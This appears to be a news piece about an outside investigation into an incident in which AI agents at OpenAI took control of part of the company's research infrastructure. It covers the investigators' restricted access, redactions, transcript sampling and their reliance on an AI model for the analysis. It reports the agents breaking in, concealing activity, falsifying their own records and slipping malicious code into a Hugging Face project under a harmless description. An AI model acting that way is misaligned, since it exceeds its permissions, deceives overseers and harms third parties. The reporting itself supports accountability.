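OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and agreed with the company on seven questions. These covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training, and the period from 14 to 19 July, when agents gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

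The investigators couldn't query the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either, because it had cut off access to the model after the incident. The investigators therefore couldn't rerun the events under different conditions to find out what had caused the behaviour. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report. It allowed them to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR says that the report mentions any other redaction important to its conclusions.

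On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third, OpenAI added a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300, and the investigators substantially revised their account. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the main board in the week they studied. If OpenAI had shared only the first set, five teams of investigators could all have reached the same incomplete account.

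The agents had also experimented with falsifying their own records. METR found false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts. The entries it found were all small, obvious tests of the technique, but it couldn't rule out larger changes that had left no trace.

The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that had made up about 5% of the agents under investigation. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had tried to slip malicious code into a Hugging Face project under a harmless description. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. A second team could test the analysis by repeating it on the same transcripts with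 an unrelated model.

Jackson and Ford object that the company responsible for the incident chose the investigators and decided what they saw. METR praises OpenAI for answering questions openly and inviting the team back twice. Both accounts can be true because OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary. Goyal and colleagues note that the incident didn't trigger compulsory reporting under California's SB 53. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk, and the relevant part excludes what a model does during an evaluation.
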